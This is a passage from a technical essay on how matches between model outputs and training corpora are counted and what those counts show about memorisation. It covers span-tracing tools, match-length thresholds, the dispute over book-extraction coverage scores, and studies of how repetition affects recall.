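$$(10^{-3})^5=10^{-15}$$

Another span has ten tokens that are each ten times as common, at one in a hundred. Its score is

$$(10^{-2})^{10}=10^{-20}$$

The longer span scores as 100,000 times rarer, although every word in it is more common. Neither score depends on how often the span itself occurs, so either span could be in one document or in ten thousand.

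The unigram score was a reasonable choice for a tool meant to show readers interesting matches. An earlier version kept the longest spans, and switching to the unigram score raised the share of first-ranked documents that were relevant from 57% to 64%. The earlier version also discarded spans with more than 10 occurrences because of a technical limitation. Liu and colleagues later removed this cutoff, reasoning that many documents have more than 10 copies in the pre-training data and that the results would be incomplete without them.

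A more basic problem with using the filter as evidence of memorisation is that the number of spans it keeps depends only on the length of the answer. It returns 23 "rare" spans for any 450-token answer with at least that many matches, whether the model recited a chapter of a novel or wrote an original letter of complaint. Because the filter only ranks spans within an answer, it cannot show that an answer contains no memorised text.

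Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the output, or as supporting evidence or citations for it. Elsewhere in the paper, they say the method relies on the heuristic that documents with matching text are likely to have influenced the answer. The heuristic is plausible on average, but it can't establish where any particular sentence came from.

Others draw a stronger conclusion from the matches. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) first describe OLMoTrace as a way of finding content that a model "may have memorised", but a few pages later they write that it links outputs "directly to their memorised origins". One of their examples is a short biography of Celine Dion, where the matching spans include her date of birth and her Eurovision win. Many pages about her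 presumably state those facts in similar words, so a model could produce these phrases without having memorised any one page.

### SimpleTrace

OLMoTrace handles one answer at a time, and its full code is not public. For *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) wanted to check 200,000 model outputs to compare how much training text models reproduce with different kinds of prompt. They wrote SimpleTrace, an open-source program that follows the same procedure in bulk, and compared it with a version of OLMoTrace that they rebuilt from its published description. Both programs found the correct longest match in all 19,080 test lookups, and SimpleTrace was about 19 times as fast on text copied from Dolma 3, the training data of the OLMo 3 models.

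The most important difference is in how the programs merge spans. In the toy example, "the dog and the cat" and "the cat saw" share two words, so OLMoTrace would highlight all six words of "the dog and the cat saw" as one match, even though the corpus doesn't contain that sentence. SimpleTrace merges two spans only if the combined span occurs in the corpus. This difference matters little for browsing an answer, but a great deal for measuring the length of matches. For example, OLMoTrace would merge two 30-token spans that overlap by five tokens into a 55-token highlight, which would pass a 50-token threshold that neither span meets.

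SimpleTrace has a setting that lets spans run past full stops and line breaks, to avoid splitting code and lists. Barmina and colleagues used it throughout. This setting accounts for 88% of the tokens that SimpleTrace highlighted and OLMoTrace did not. It also makes the program search for the whole output as a single string. SimpleTrace still keeps one span for every 20 tokens of output, choosing those with the lowest unigram scores, so its list of "rare" spans has the same limitation.

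To check the program, the researchers gave it 360 passages from the training data. It found the text every time, and in 357 cases the documents it retrieved included the one the passage came from. The other three passages each occur in more than ten documents, and the random sample of ten missed the original.

### What makes a count wrong

Even with the whole corpus and a correct program, the count depends on several choices that papers often leave unstated.

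One choice is whether to count documents or occurrences. In the toy corpus, "the cat" occurs twice but in only one document, and on real webpages the two counts can differ by hundreds. Suffix arrays make occurrences easy to count, and the SimpleTrace study reports occurrences, but the definition of k-eidetic memorisation uses documents. A cutoff of ten occurrences would exclude a string that appears eleven times on one page and nowhere else, even though its document count is the lowest possible.

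Tokenisation can make a search miss text that is in the corpus. Infini-gram compares tokens, and a tokeniser may encode the same word differently after a space than at the start of a line. Barmina and colleagues therefore searched for each test sentence under both encodings of its first word when checking that it was absent from the corpus. Cutting a word can also change its tokens, so for spans that started or ended in the middle of a word, they removed up to five tokens from each end before counting.

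Infini-gram mini avoids this problem by indexing the raw bytes of the text instead of tokens. But a search for "cat" will also count "category" and "concatenate". This hardly matters for a long passage, but it can inflate the count of a short one.

Differences in spacing and punctuation have the same effect as tokenisation errors. If one copy of a paragraph has line breaks where another has spaces, or curly quotation marks where another has straight ones, an exact search treats them as different strings. SimpleTrace partly allows for this by also standardising spaces and characters and then looking for documents that contain the whole output, but the counts still come from exact matches.

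Near-duplicates cause larger errors, in either direction. In templated pages like the stock-options articles, a span that includes a price may have a count of one, while a span that stops just before it may have a high count. In the first case, exact matching treats variants of one common text as many unique strings. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* reports how common such near-duplicates are in The Pile, a public training dataset.

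In a 2024 paper, researchers sampled sequences by how often they repeat and then searched for inexact copies. Of the sequences that occur 32 times, 10% had more than 32 near-duplicates, so exact matching found less than half of the copies of those sequences. The true figure is probably higher, because the search covered only sequences that themselves had exact duplicates.

The opposite error occurs when a span falls in text that near-duplicate documents share. Barmina and colleagues noticed that in Dolma 3 the copies of a span often come from near-duplicate documents stored next to each other. Such a span could have a document count of five when all five documents are versions of one page. A strict cutoff might then discard the span as common, although only one source published it.

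Small changes in the model's own output also distort counts. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) took fragments of code from a collection of 100,000 snippets, replaced some of the recurring names with random strings, as a programmer might rename variables, and tested how well OLMoTrace could find the original. Their measure is 100% if the true source always ranks first and 50% if it always ranks second. With 60-token fragments, OLMoTrace scored 44%, compared with 90% for their own method, which looks for overall similarity rather than an unbroken match. Each new name interrupts the match and leaves short pieces that many other files also contain, so a lightly edited copy of a rare file can look like a collection of common phrases.

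An index may also leave out part of what the model trained on. Developers usually train a model on a huge general corpus and then on smaller, more selective collections, including examples of good answers. OLMoTrace covers all of these stages. In one of its demonstrations, a line of the calculation a model used to solve a competition problem appeared in the data from the final stage. An index of the general corpus alone might have given that line a count of zero. Barmina and colleagues indexed only pre-training data, which is one reason they did not test chat models.

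The number of copies in an index is also not the number of times the model trained on the text. Comma, one of the models in the SimpleTrace study, trained on two trillion tokens from a dataset of about 464 billion, so on average it trained on each document more than four times. OLMoTrace's index leaves out sources from the middle stage of training that had already appeared in the first, so a document used in both stages counts only once.

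### When the corpus is secret

Most developers of commercial models do not publish their training data, so outsiders have to search a substitute. The oldest is a web search engine, which the GPT-2 researchers used before OpenAI checked their results. The other is a collection of public datasets, such as the nine terabytes that Nasr and colleagues assembled to study ChatGPT and other models with unpublished training data.

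Nasr and colleagues looked for 494 ChatGPT outputs both on the web and in their own collection. They found 150 on the web by searching Google by hand, but only 70 in the collection. Part of the difference may come from the matching rule, because the people checking the web accepted nearly identical text. Still, the collection clearly missed a good deal of text that was on the web.

A web search can also return matching pages that were never in the training data. Some may have been published after the model was trained, or even contain text that the model wrote. Search engines also omit some pages, as Liu and colleagues point out in their paper on OLMoTrace, and other pages disappear from the web after a developer has copied them. A hit is good evidence that the text exists somewhere, but the number of results is a poor estimate of how many training documents contain it.

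The main risk with a merged collection is missing matches, so Nasr and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound on memorisation. When they searched only 200 gigabytes, they found slightly under 20% of the matches they found in the full nine terabytes. They estimated that doubling the collection might add another 20%. The choice of data also mattered. RefinedWeb, at about one terabyte, contributed the fewest matches, and nearly everything they found in the two terabytes of RedPajama was also in one of the other datasets.

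They were somewhat reassured that models mostly reproduce text with many copies, because a substitute collection is most likely to contain such text. But the inference from rarity depends on matches such as a passage from a single obscure page, which the collection is most likely to lack.

The counts in a merged collection can be too high or too low. Dolma and RedPajama each include a complete copy of an older dataset called C4, so combining them would count every C4 page twice. Nasr and colleagues removed duplicate documents to avoid this, but that also removes repetition that may have been in the secret corpus. Collections of web crawls have a similar problem, because a crawler may save the same page on several visits.

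The same search can give very different results in two real training corpora. Barmina and colleagues searched for 2,000 everyday English sentences and found 358 of them in Comma's training data and 826 in Dolma 3. A text that appears once in a substitute collection could therefore be absent from the model's actual training data, or appear there thousands of times.

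## How long a match must be

Even a correct count from the right corpus is weak evidence of memorisation if the match is short. A string of words gets rarer as it gets longer, until at some length nobody has written it before. Just below that length, its count is usually very low, whether or not the model memorised anything.

### How the count falls as a phrase grows

Suppose a model writes a note to a neighbour that begins "Thank you for your help with the garden last weekend and for the tomatoes". The table gives invented counts of how often the opening phrase appears in a large corpus as the phrase grows one word at a time.

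| Words | Span | Document count |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | thank you for your | 9,000,000 |
| 5 | thank you for your help | 2,000,000 |
| 6 | thank you for your help with | 400,000 |
| 7 | thank you for your help with the | 90,000 |
| 8 | thank you for your help with the garden | 300 |
| 9 | thank you for your help with the garden last | 8 |
| 10 | thank you for your help with the garden last weekend | 1 |
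| 11 | thank you for your help with the garden last weekend and | 0 |

The number of matching documents can never rise from one row to the next, because every document that contains a longer span also contains the shorter spans inside it. At ten words, only one document matches, perhaps a post on a gardening forum. It matches only because both texts thank somebody for help with a garden, and they differ at the eleventh word. Someone who saw only the count might still conclude that the model had memorised the document.

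Almost any fluent new sentence contains spans like this. Its first few words are common and the sentence as a whole is new, so the number of matches must fall from a large number to zero as words are added. It may skip some values, such as by dropping from six to zero, but a single added word seldom takes it from thousands to zero.

A rough calculation gives the length at which a span becomes rare. Suppose that each token has, on average, a probability $q$ of following the tokens before it, and that the corpus has $N$ tokens. An $n$-token span should then occur about $Nq^n$ times, which falls to one when

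$$n\approx\frac{\log N}{\log(1/q)}$$

The OLMoTrace index has about 4.6 trillion tokens. If $q$ is one in ten, a 13-token span should occur there about once. For more predictable text, that length rises to 21 tokens when $q$ is one in four and 42 when $q$ is one in two. The formula makes the simplifying assumption that the span is equally likely to start at any position in the corpus. With $q$ at one in ten, a corpus ten times as large adds only one token to the length.

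A 15-token match with the training data is ordinary in a model's output, though some matches that short may well involve memorisation. Barmina and colleagues prompted three open models with sentences that did not occur in their training data, let them write up to 256 tokens, and recorded the longest match in each output. The average was between 13 and 18 tokens. It rose to between 25 and 32 when they used the first 50 tokens of a training document as the prompt.

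If a model copied a passage from an obscure novel that appears in three documents in the corpus, the count would start high, as it did for the note about the garden. It might fall to three within a dozen words, but unlike the count for the note, it would then stay there for as long as the model kept copying. The useful evidence is how far the match continues after the count has become low, which the count alone does not show.

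Length is a proxy for how hard a string is to predict, and sometimes a poor one. A random 128-bit identifier, like the one GPT-2 produced, has 32 hexadecimal digits, so it takes up at most a few dozen tokens. Yet the chance of guessing it is about $3\times10^{-39}$, roughly the same as for 39 tokens of prose with $q = 0.1$. A 50-token threshold would discard it unless the text around it matched too. A threshold long enough for prose will therefore miss some of the strings that matter most for privacy.

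### Why maximal matching spans are usually rare

Low counts are even less informative when the search looks for maximal matching spans. Such a span can't be extended by a word on either side without its count falling to zero. In the garden example, the search would report the ten-word span with a count of one, but not the eight-word span with a count of 300. Throughout an answer, it reports each matching phrase at its greatest length, where its nonzero count is lowest.

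Liu and colleagues give this as the reason why most of OLMoTrace's spans occur no more than 10 times. A count cutoff of 10 would therefore remove few of them. Finding that 80% of the maximal spans in a model's output had counts of 10 or less would not show that the model tends to memorise rare text, because a letter that a person wrote this morning would probably give a similar figure.

Maximal spans with high counts have often ended for some other reason. OLMoTrace stops a span at a full stop, and an output may end while its count is still high. Barmina and colleagues found that when they prompted models with ordinary sentences, most outputs that matched the corpus from beginning to end were short, such as "Thank you!". For one combination of model and corpus, the rate of these full matches did not differ significantly from the rate with training prefixes. But when the researchers counted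 only full matches of at least 50 tokens, they found at most 3 in 10,000 outputs with ordinary sentences, compared with 14 to 52 in 10,000 with training prefixes.

Counting runs of a fixed length avoids most of this selection effect. A researcher can look up every 50-token run in the output and compare how often the matching runs occur in the corpus. Because the length is fixed, no run has been extended to the point where one more token would leave it without a match.

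### Testing many spans and many outputs

An unlikely coincidence becomes likely when a researcher checks enough spans. An output of $L$ tokens contains $L(L+1)/2$ spans, so a 450-token answer contains 101,475. A search for maximal spans in effect tests all of them.

Fixing the match length reduces the number of tests, but a large output still involves many. Suppose a run of the chosen length has a one-in-a-million chance of matching something in the corpus by accident (another invented figure). A 450-token answer contains 401 runs of 50 tokens, so the chance of an accidental match in it is at most about 0.04%. But in the experiments on open models, Nasr and colleagues had each model write a billion tokens, which at the same rate would contain about a thousand accidental matches. These would tend to cluster because neighbouring runs overlap, and each cluster could look like one convincing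 passage.

Cooper and colleagues give a similar warning about the calibrated test in their 2026 paper. The false-positive rate a researcher chooses applies to each passage separately, and does not limit the number of mistakes across a whole set. At a rate of 1%, testing 5,000 passages the model had never seen would produce up to 50 false claims of memorisation on average. If the researcher then published only the most striking examples, readers could not tell how many passages had been tested.

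Raising the threshold by a few tokens can make up for a large increase in the number of tests. If each additional token has a one-in-ten chance of matching by accident, six more tokens offset a millionfold increase in the number of runs tested. This is a good reason to set the threshold well above the longest coincidental match observed, as Nasr and colleagues did.

### Where the 50-token threshold comes from

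To set their threshold, Nasr and colleagues took news articles written after the creation of RedPajama, the largest training dataset they considered, and measured how much the articles overlapped with existing text. Apart from direct quotations, which are copies, they found no shared run longer than 25 tokens. They doubled this to 50 tokens, or about 37 English words, to be "extremely conservative".

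The reasoning is sound, because a dataset can't contain an article that nobody had yet written, but the test measures coincidence only in news prose. Code, legal documents and completed forms repeat longer stretches of existing text than journalism does. Excluding quotations also requires someone to decide what counts as one. Finally, the articles were written by people. A language model tends to choose probable words, so its outputs may overlap with existing text somewhat more than a reporter's would.

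The rough formula above implies that a 50-token span should occur about once in 4.6 trillion tokens if each token has a probability of about 56%. Ordinary prose is much less predictable than that, so a 50-token threshold leaves a wide margin. Web pages filled in from a template can easily be more predictable, so even 50 tokens may not be enough for them. Ten tokens are far too few. Cooper and colleagues found that OLMo 2 reproduced unseen ten-token endings about a quarter as often as endings from its training data.

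Nasr and colleagues combined the length rule with an entropy filter, because 50 blank spaces in a row would otherwise pass. Entropy here measures how varied a string is. Their one-sentence description gives no formula or cutoff, but the usual calculation is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the string taken up by the $i$-th distinct token. Fifty copies of the same token have an entropy of 0 bits, and 50 different tokens have 5.6. A list of 25 different numbers with a comma after each comes to about 3.3, because half of its tokens are commas. Requiring high entropy removes strings of this kind.

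The entropy filter does not remove text that is varied but predictable. The MIT licence passes easily, as would the Lord's Prayer. For a similar purpose, Barmina and colleagues dropped an output if zlib could compress it to less than a tenth of its size and fewer than half of its visible characters were letters. This removed outputs such as a vertical bar repeated on every line, which matches empty tables in any large corpus. The filter removed at most 75 of the 10,000 outputs in any setting, so degenerate text was a small problem in that study compared with short matches.

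### Thresholds set for other purposes

Other researchers use other lengths, often because they are asking a different question. According to Barmina and colleagues, Huang and colleagues introduced a measure in 2024 under which a sequence counts as memorised if the model reproduces at least 32 tokens of it from a prefix of at most 32. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark by Mueller and colleagues that uses a legal threshold of 160 characters. For the commercial chatbots, Ahmed and colleagues kept only blocks with at least 100 matching words.

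| Shortest match | Approximate length in words | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 32 tokens | 24 | Deciding whether a model continues a known text correctly |
| 160 characters | 27 | Comparing how well models comply with copyright law |
| 50 tokens | 37 | Finding training text anywhere in a very large corpus |
| 100 words | 100 | Measuring how much of a book a model reproduces, allowing for small differences |

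A threshold of 32 tokens is easier to defend when the researcher has chosen the target in advance, because the output then has to match one particular continuation rather than text at any of the several trillion positions in a searched corpus. With $q$ at one in ten, searching the OLMoTrace index raises the chance of a coincidental match about as much as shortening the match by 13 tokens. Even with a target chosen in advance, though, a model may correctly complete predictable text, such as a stock phrase, without having memorised the document that the researcher took it from.

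A court or legislature may decide that copying fewer than 160 characters is too minor to matter, but that legal threshold doesn't measure how likely a model is to write the same 160 characters by coincidence. A match longer than the threshold can still be weak evidence of memorisation, and a shorter one can be strong evidence, as with the random identifier.

### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

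How much a short match can prove became openly disputed in 2026. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced large parts of copyrighted books after fine-tuning, a relatively short round of additional training. For some books the share reached 85–90%, on a measure that counts matches as short as five words.

The researchers divided books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarise each at about half its length, keeping the order of the sentences. They then fine-tuned the models to turn the summaries back into the original text. For testing, they gave the models summaries of 81 books left out of the fine-tuning and generated 100 versions of every excerpt. In some experiments they fine-tuned a model on one author and tested it on another book by the same author. In others they fine-tuned only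 on Haruki Murakami and tested on 32 other authors.

To calculate a book's coverage, they look for every run of at least five words that a generated version shares with any part of the book. From each run they remove any stretch of five or more words that also appears in the summary, and they count the remaining pieces as covered if they are still at least five words long. The score is the share of the book's words covered by at least one version. For example, if one version matches words 101 to 107 and another matches words 106 to 113, together they cover 13 words, even though neither version contains more than eight of them in a row.

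Cooper and colleagues list the paper among studies that overstate extraction because their sequences are too short or their prompts leak the text. Cooper has also objected that the paper lacks a negative control, which would apply the same procedure to books that the models could not have memorised.

The researchers also report the longest run of matching words in any single version, so the objection about length is easy to check against their results.

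| Book and model | Words covered | Longest run in one version | Runs longer than 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Never Let Me Go*, GPT-4o | 60.8% | 225 words | 117 |
| *Americanah*, GPT-4o | 38.5% | 212 words | 30 |
| *Normal People*, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38.9% | 18 words | 0 |
| *Normal People*, GPT-4o before fine-tuning | 6.7% | 13 words | 0 |

*Selected results from Liu and colleagues, who fine-tuned each model on other books by the same author except in the last row.*

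The scores for *Americanah* and for DeepSeek's version of *Normal People* are almost the same, but the evidence behind them is very different. *Americanah* has a run of 212 words, which can't be a coincidence. For *Normal People*, the longest run is about half the length of a 50-token match, so the coverage seems to come entirely from short pieces. These run lengths come from comparing each version only with the excerpt it was based on, so they could miss a longer copy from elsewhere in the book. By Cooper's count, 24 of the study's 243 combinations of book and model have coverage between 20% and 51% but no run longer than 20 words.

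The summaries make short matches even weaker evidence of memorisation. Suppose a summary says "Marta and her brother Jon leave the party and walk back towards the old boathouse", and the novel has "Marta and Jon walked back to the boathouse". A model that had never seen the novel could easily write the same eight words from the summary. The summary and the novel don't share five words in a row, so the trimming step would not remove the match, and the measure would count all eight words as memorised.

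Several findings support Liu and colleagues. Given the same kind of summary before fine-tuning, GPT-4o covered an average of only 7.4% of a book, with no run longer than 26 words, so a summary alone is not enough to produce the high scores. After fine-tuning on Murakami, the models also reproduced long passages by other authors, which they can't have learned from Murakami. Coverage was higher for books with more Goodreads ratings (a rank correlation of 0.70), as expected if models memorise more of the text that appears often in their training data. The three models tended to reproduce the same books, but this is weaker evidence because all three received the same summaries.

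The researchers also fine-tuned models on synthetic stories and describe the resulting extraction as "near-zero". Cooper replies that, by the paper's own measure, GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* rose from 6.3% before this training to 19.4% after it. GPT-4o produced hardly any long runs, so "near-zero" fits those but not the coverage score. If 19.4% counts as close to zero in a control, a similar score elsewhere can't show that a model memorised a fifth of a book.

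Liu and colleagues do not seem to have replied separately to Cooper's criticism, and their paper does not cite it. However, the paper's current version includes two tests that bear on the objections. In one, they compared the text generated for one book with an unrelated book. The generated text covered 11.1% of the unrelated book on average, compared with 35.2% of the right book when they fine-tuned the model on the same author's work and 48.5% when they fine-tuned it on Murakami's. The researchers conclude that the scores reflect genuine memorisation. Memorisation probably does explain much of the difference, but the test also shows that common phrases alone can cover a tenth of a novel when a model has 100 attempts at every excerpt. The test also can't measure leakage, because a summary of one book doesn't supply the names and events of another.

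The researchers also tested whether summaries that shared more words with an excerpt led to longer matches. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, they found almost no relation, with every correlation within 0.09 of zero. This is good evidence that the summaries did not produce the long matches. But the test used only the longest match for each excerpt, while the objection is about the many short matches that also count towards coverage.

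Cooper accepts that a model could not assemble a run of 200 words from a summary. The study's longest run in a single version was over 460 words, and DeepSeek reproduced more than 400 words of an essay by Joan Didion almost unchanged. These results support the claim that fine-tuning can bring out long memorised passages, including passages by authors whose work was not in the fine-tuning data. They don't support treating 85–90% coverage as the share of a book that a model memorised, or treating the matched text as a readable substitute for the book.

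The long runs also show that a count can be a poor guide even when a match is plainly memorised. Liu and colleagues searched two web corpora, of 3.7 and 4.5 trillion tokens, for the 50 longest runs from each book. About 90% of the runs longer than 150 words had no exact match in either corpus, but this fell to about 13% when the researchers ignored capitals and punctuation. The tested models' training data is secret and may well have included the complete books, since 80 of the 81 are in well-known pirated collections. An exact search of these two corpora would therefore give most of the study's strongest evidence a count of zero, which is lower than the count of one for the thank-you note in the invented example.

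Nobody yet knows how much of the coverage score comes from something other than memorisation. As a control, Cooper proposes repeating the whole procedure, including the summaries, on novels published after the models' training data was collected. The summaries would reveal as much as before, but the models could not have memorised the novels, so any coverage would have to come from words leaked by the summaries and from common phrases.

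## What the count says about memorisation

When a match is long enough to take seriously but appears in only one training document, the low count affects the case for memorisation in two opposite ways. Models mostly memorise text that they trained on many times, so they are unlikely to have memorised text from a single document. But if a model does produce that text word for word, other explanations are harder to find, because a model is often unlikely to write such rare text without having memorised it.

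Which of these matters more depends on their sizes. In experiments since 2020, repetition has consistently affected memorisation in the same direction, but the size of the effect varies a great deal from one model to another.

### The Reddit links in GPT-2

An early measurement of memorisation came from the attack on GPT-2. One of the model's training documents was a page on the text-sharing site Pastebin that listed links to Reddit discussions, some of them hundreds of times. Each link contained a six-character code, followed by the title of the discussion. The code was too random to guess, so a model that produced a whole link must have memorised it.

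Carlini and colleagues gave three sizes of GPT-2 the text before the code, generated 10,000 continuations, and checked whether each link appeared exactly. If a link did not appear, they made the task easier by also supplying the code and using beam search to look for the title.

| Times the link occurs on the page | Links | Largest GPT-2 | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 359 | 1 | produced | produced | produced with help |
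| 113 | 1 | produced | produced | missed |
| 33 to 76 | 8 | produced all 8 | produced 2, and 4 more with help | missed all 8 |
| 8 to 17 | 3 | missed all 3 | missed all 3 | missed all 3 |

*Results for the 13 links that Carlini and colleagues list.*

The largest model produced every link that occurred 33 times or more and none of the others. GPT-2 made about 12 passes through its training data, so 33 occurrences come to roughly 400 exposures, and 17 occurrences to roughly 200.

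All 13 links have a document count of one, so they are equally rare by the definition of k-eidetic memorisation. Yet the largest model had memorised ten of them and apparently not the other three. The ten had higher occurrence counts, a difference that the document count does not show. The figure of 33 occurrences is not a general threshold. It comes from a handful of links on a single page, which the researchers picked because GPT-2 had already reproduced text from it.

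### More copies, more recall

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, ran a much larger test on GPT-Neo, a family of models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. They sorted sequences from the training data by how often each occurred, from twice to about 900 times, and drew 1,000 from each narrow band of counts. They repeated this for ten sequence lengths, which gave about 500,000 sequences. The model received all but the last 50 tokens of a sequence and had to reproduce those tokens exactly with greedy decoding.

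Each doubling of the number of copies added about the same number of percentage points to the share of sequences that the models completed. Given 150 tokens of context, the 2.7-billion-parameter model completed 53.6% of the sequences that occurred 100 times. The models rarely completed sequences with only a few copies, but they did complete some.

Two other factors, model size and prompt length, had effects of a similar size. A model with ten times as many parameters completed 19 percentage points more of the sample. The largest model completed 33% of the sequences with 50 tokens of context and 65% with 450. Converting a count into a probability of memorisation therefore requires knowing the model and the prompt. The percentages overstate how much of the corpus GPT-Neo memorised, because the sample contained far more repeated text than the corpus does.

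The researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on a different dataset. It completed about 6% of the sequences, compared with 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size. Most of GPT-2's successes were number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. Predictable text like this could therefore explain about one in seven of GPT-Neo's successes. The share is smaller if GPT-2 memorised a few of the sequences itself, which is possible because it also trained on web pages.

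That average covers all counts. Easy text could make up a much larger share of the successes among rare sequences, where GPT-Neo seldom succeeded. The researchers looked at infrequent sequences that the largest model had completed and found that these "tend to be easily completed text". This is a direct problem for inferring memorisation from rarity, because a model could have completed many of these long, rare sequences word for word without memorising anything.

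Predictability can reverse the usual effect of the count. The researchers also tested T5, a family of models that fill in tokens removed from a passage. T5 restored at least 6.2% of the sequences that occurred 138 to 158 times, but fewer than 5.1% of those that occurred 159 to 196 times. Most sequences in the less frequent group were mainly blank space, which is easy to predict.

### Text that a model produces unprompted

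Carlini and colleagues prompted models with prefixes from the training data, which real users seldom do. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) instead let models generate text freely and counted how often each 100-character string from the training data appeared. On average, the models produced a string that occurred ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once.

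If the rate of production grows as a power of the number of copies $d$, these figures give the exponent:

$$\text{rate}\propto d^{\alpha},\qquad 10^{\alpha}\approx 1000,\qquad \alpha\approx 3$$

A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would have an exponent of 1, and would generate a string that occurs ten times in the data ten times as often as one that occurs once. These models generated it about 1,000 times as often. Freely generated text will therefore contain very little text that occurs only once in the corpus, even though such text makes up much of the corpus.

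A string of 100 characters is only about 17 words long, so some of the matches were probably stock phrases. Longer strings turned up less often, but the relation between the number of copies in the training data and how often the model produced the string had nearly the same shape.

Removing duplicates from the training data is a more direct test. Kandpal and colleagues compared two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one trained on C4, a collection of web pages, and the other on a version of C4 from which other researchers had deleted repeated strings of 50 tokens or more. In a million samples from each, the first model reproduced about 1.43 million different 400-character training sequences and the second about 68,000, roughly 20 times fewer.

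In the 2022 tests with true prefixes, Carlini and colleagues found a smaller benefit from the same kind of deduplication. Among sequences that had occurred fewer than 35 times in the original C4, the share that the model completed fell from 3.6% to 1.2%. Deduplication made no difference for sequences with more than about 100 copies. They suspect that near-duplicates remained, because an exact search cannot find every version of a text that exists in hundreds of slightly different copies.

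These results come from small, early models, and their percentages are now mostly of historical interest. They also don't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of predictability, because text that occurs often, such as licences and menus, tends to be more regular than text that occurs once.

### Copies inserted at random

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, separated the effect of repetition from how predictable a text already is by controlling how often each text occurred. They randomly assigned book passages, biographies, exam questions and other texts to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training data, with fewer levels for smaller sets. They removed 7,540 documents that already contained some of this material, then trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Because the number of copies was random, texts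 with 64 copies were, on average, inherently no easier to predict than texts with none.

The researchers measured memorisation by checking how well the model's predictions separate inserted texts from held-back texts of the same kind. The score in the table is the chance that the model gives a higher average probability per token to a randomly chosen inserted text than to a randomly chosen held-back one. A score of 0.5 means the predictions separate the two groups no better than chance.

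| Copies in training | Passages from little-read books | Synthetic biographies | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

*Scores for the model with 8 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, from Wei and colleagues, rounded to two decimals.*

On average, texts were hardly detectable after a single copy and almost impossible to miss after 64. Repetition must be the cause, because nothing else differed systematically between the groups. Even with an average near 0.5, the model could still have memorised a few of the texts that appeared once in its training data, and the best of the four detection methods reached 0.58 on exam questions with one copy. With the smaller corpus, one copy improved the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on some of the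 tests.

A text with a given number of copies left a weaker trace in the model trained on 500 billion tokens than in the one trained on 100 billion, because its copies made up a smaller share of the training data. Memorisation also depended on when the copies appeared in training, which a corpus count doesn't show. When the researchers inserted all the copies during the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten them, but when they inserted them all during the last quarter, it memorised more than when the copies were spread evenly.

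The number of copies needed to detect memorisation also depends on the test. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus gave detectably higher probabilities to Wikipedia passages with four copies than to unseen passages. In an extraction test, which checks whether the model completes passages exactly, it did no better on the copied passages than on unseen ones until they had 16 copies. Extraction therefore misses some memorisation of rare text, and the few rare passages that can be extracted are an unusual group.

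A sentence's exact count can also be low when the information in it is common. In one variant, Wei and colleagues replaced the repeated copies of each biography with differently worded versions. The models could still supply the person's details. For heavily repeated biographies, the larger model was better at supplying them from the name alone than a model trained on exact copies. An exact search for any one sentence would have found few copies, although the model had trained on the facts many times.

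### When repetition stops mattering

Repetition leads to verbatim recall only under the usual way of training. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Swiss developers of Apertus, a pair of open models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, used a different method called Goldfish loss. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to predict every token in a document. Goldfish loss skips some of the tokens, which are chosen by a fixed calculation on the 50 tokens before each one. Every exact copy of a passage therefore has the same gaps, and the model is never trained to fill them from that passage. If it later starts to recite the passage, it has to guess at each gap, and a wrong guess can make the text that follows diverge from the original.

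To test this, the developers inserted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of old books, up to 128 times each in the 15 trillion tokens of training data. They then gave the model 500 tokens of a passage and compared the next 500 tokens it generated with the original. One of their scores, Rouge-L, is the length of the longest series of tokens that occur in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps, divided by the length of the original.

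For the larger model, the average score was 0.178 for passages it had never seen, 0.184 for those it had seen once, and 0.188 for those it had seen 128 times. The longest unbroken match grew from about 5 tokens to about 6. Some of the output had fallen into loops, which could have lowered the scores artificially, so the developers repeated the test with random sampling. The loops largely disappeared and the scores stayed flat.

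The exceptions were 22 of the 10,672 passages, which had scores of at least 0.7. All 22 came from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution. The web contains many versions of these works with different line breaks. One extra token changes the calculation that places the gaps, so a token hidden in one version is visible in another, and the model can learn the whole passage from several incomplete copies. Near-duplicates therefore made recall possible for these models, although 128 exact copies had not.

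Hernández-Cano and colleagues also found high scores for tables, recipe lists and contents pages, which they call "false positives" because the model had probably learned the template rather than the particular text. Their test measures only recall. The Hubble results suggest that a model can assign a passage unusually high probability long before it can recite the passage, so Apertus may have memorised more than these scores indicate. Still, a high count is much weaker evidence that Apertus could recite a text than that GPT-Neo could.

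### Counterfactual memorisation

Memorisation, as all these measurements define it, grows with repetition. Counterfactual memorisation, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, usually falls with repetition. It is the difference between how well models predict a document when they have trained on it and when they have not. Each of the 400 models trained on a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 had trained on any given document and about 300 had not.

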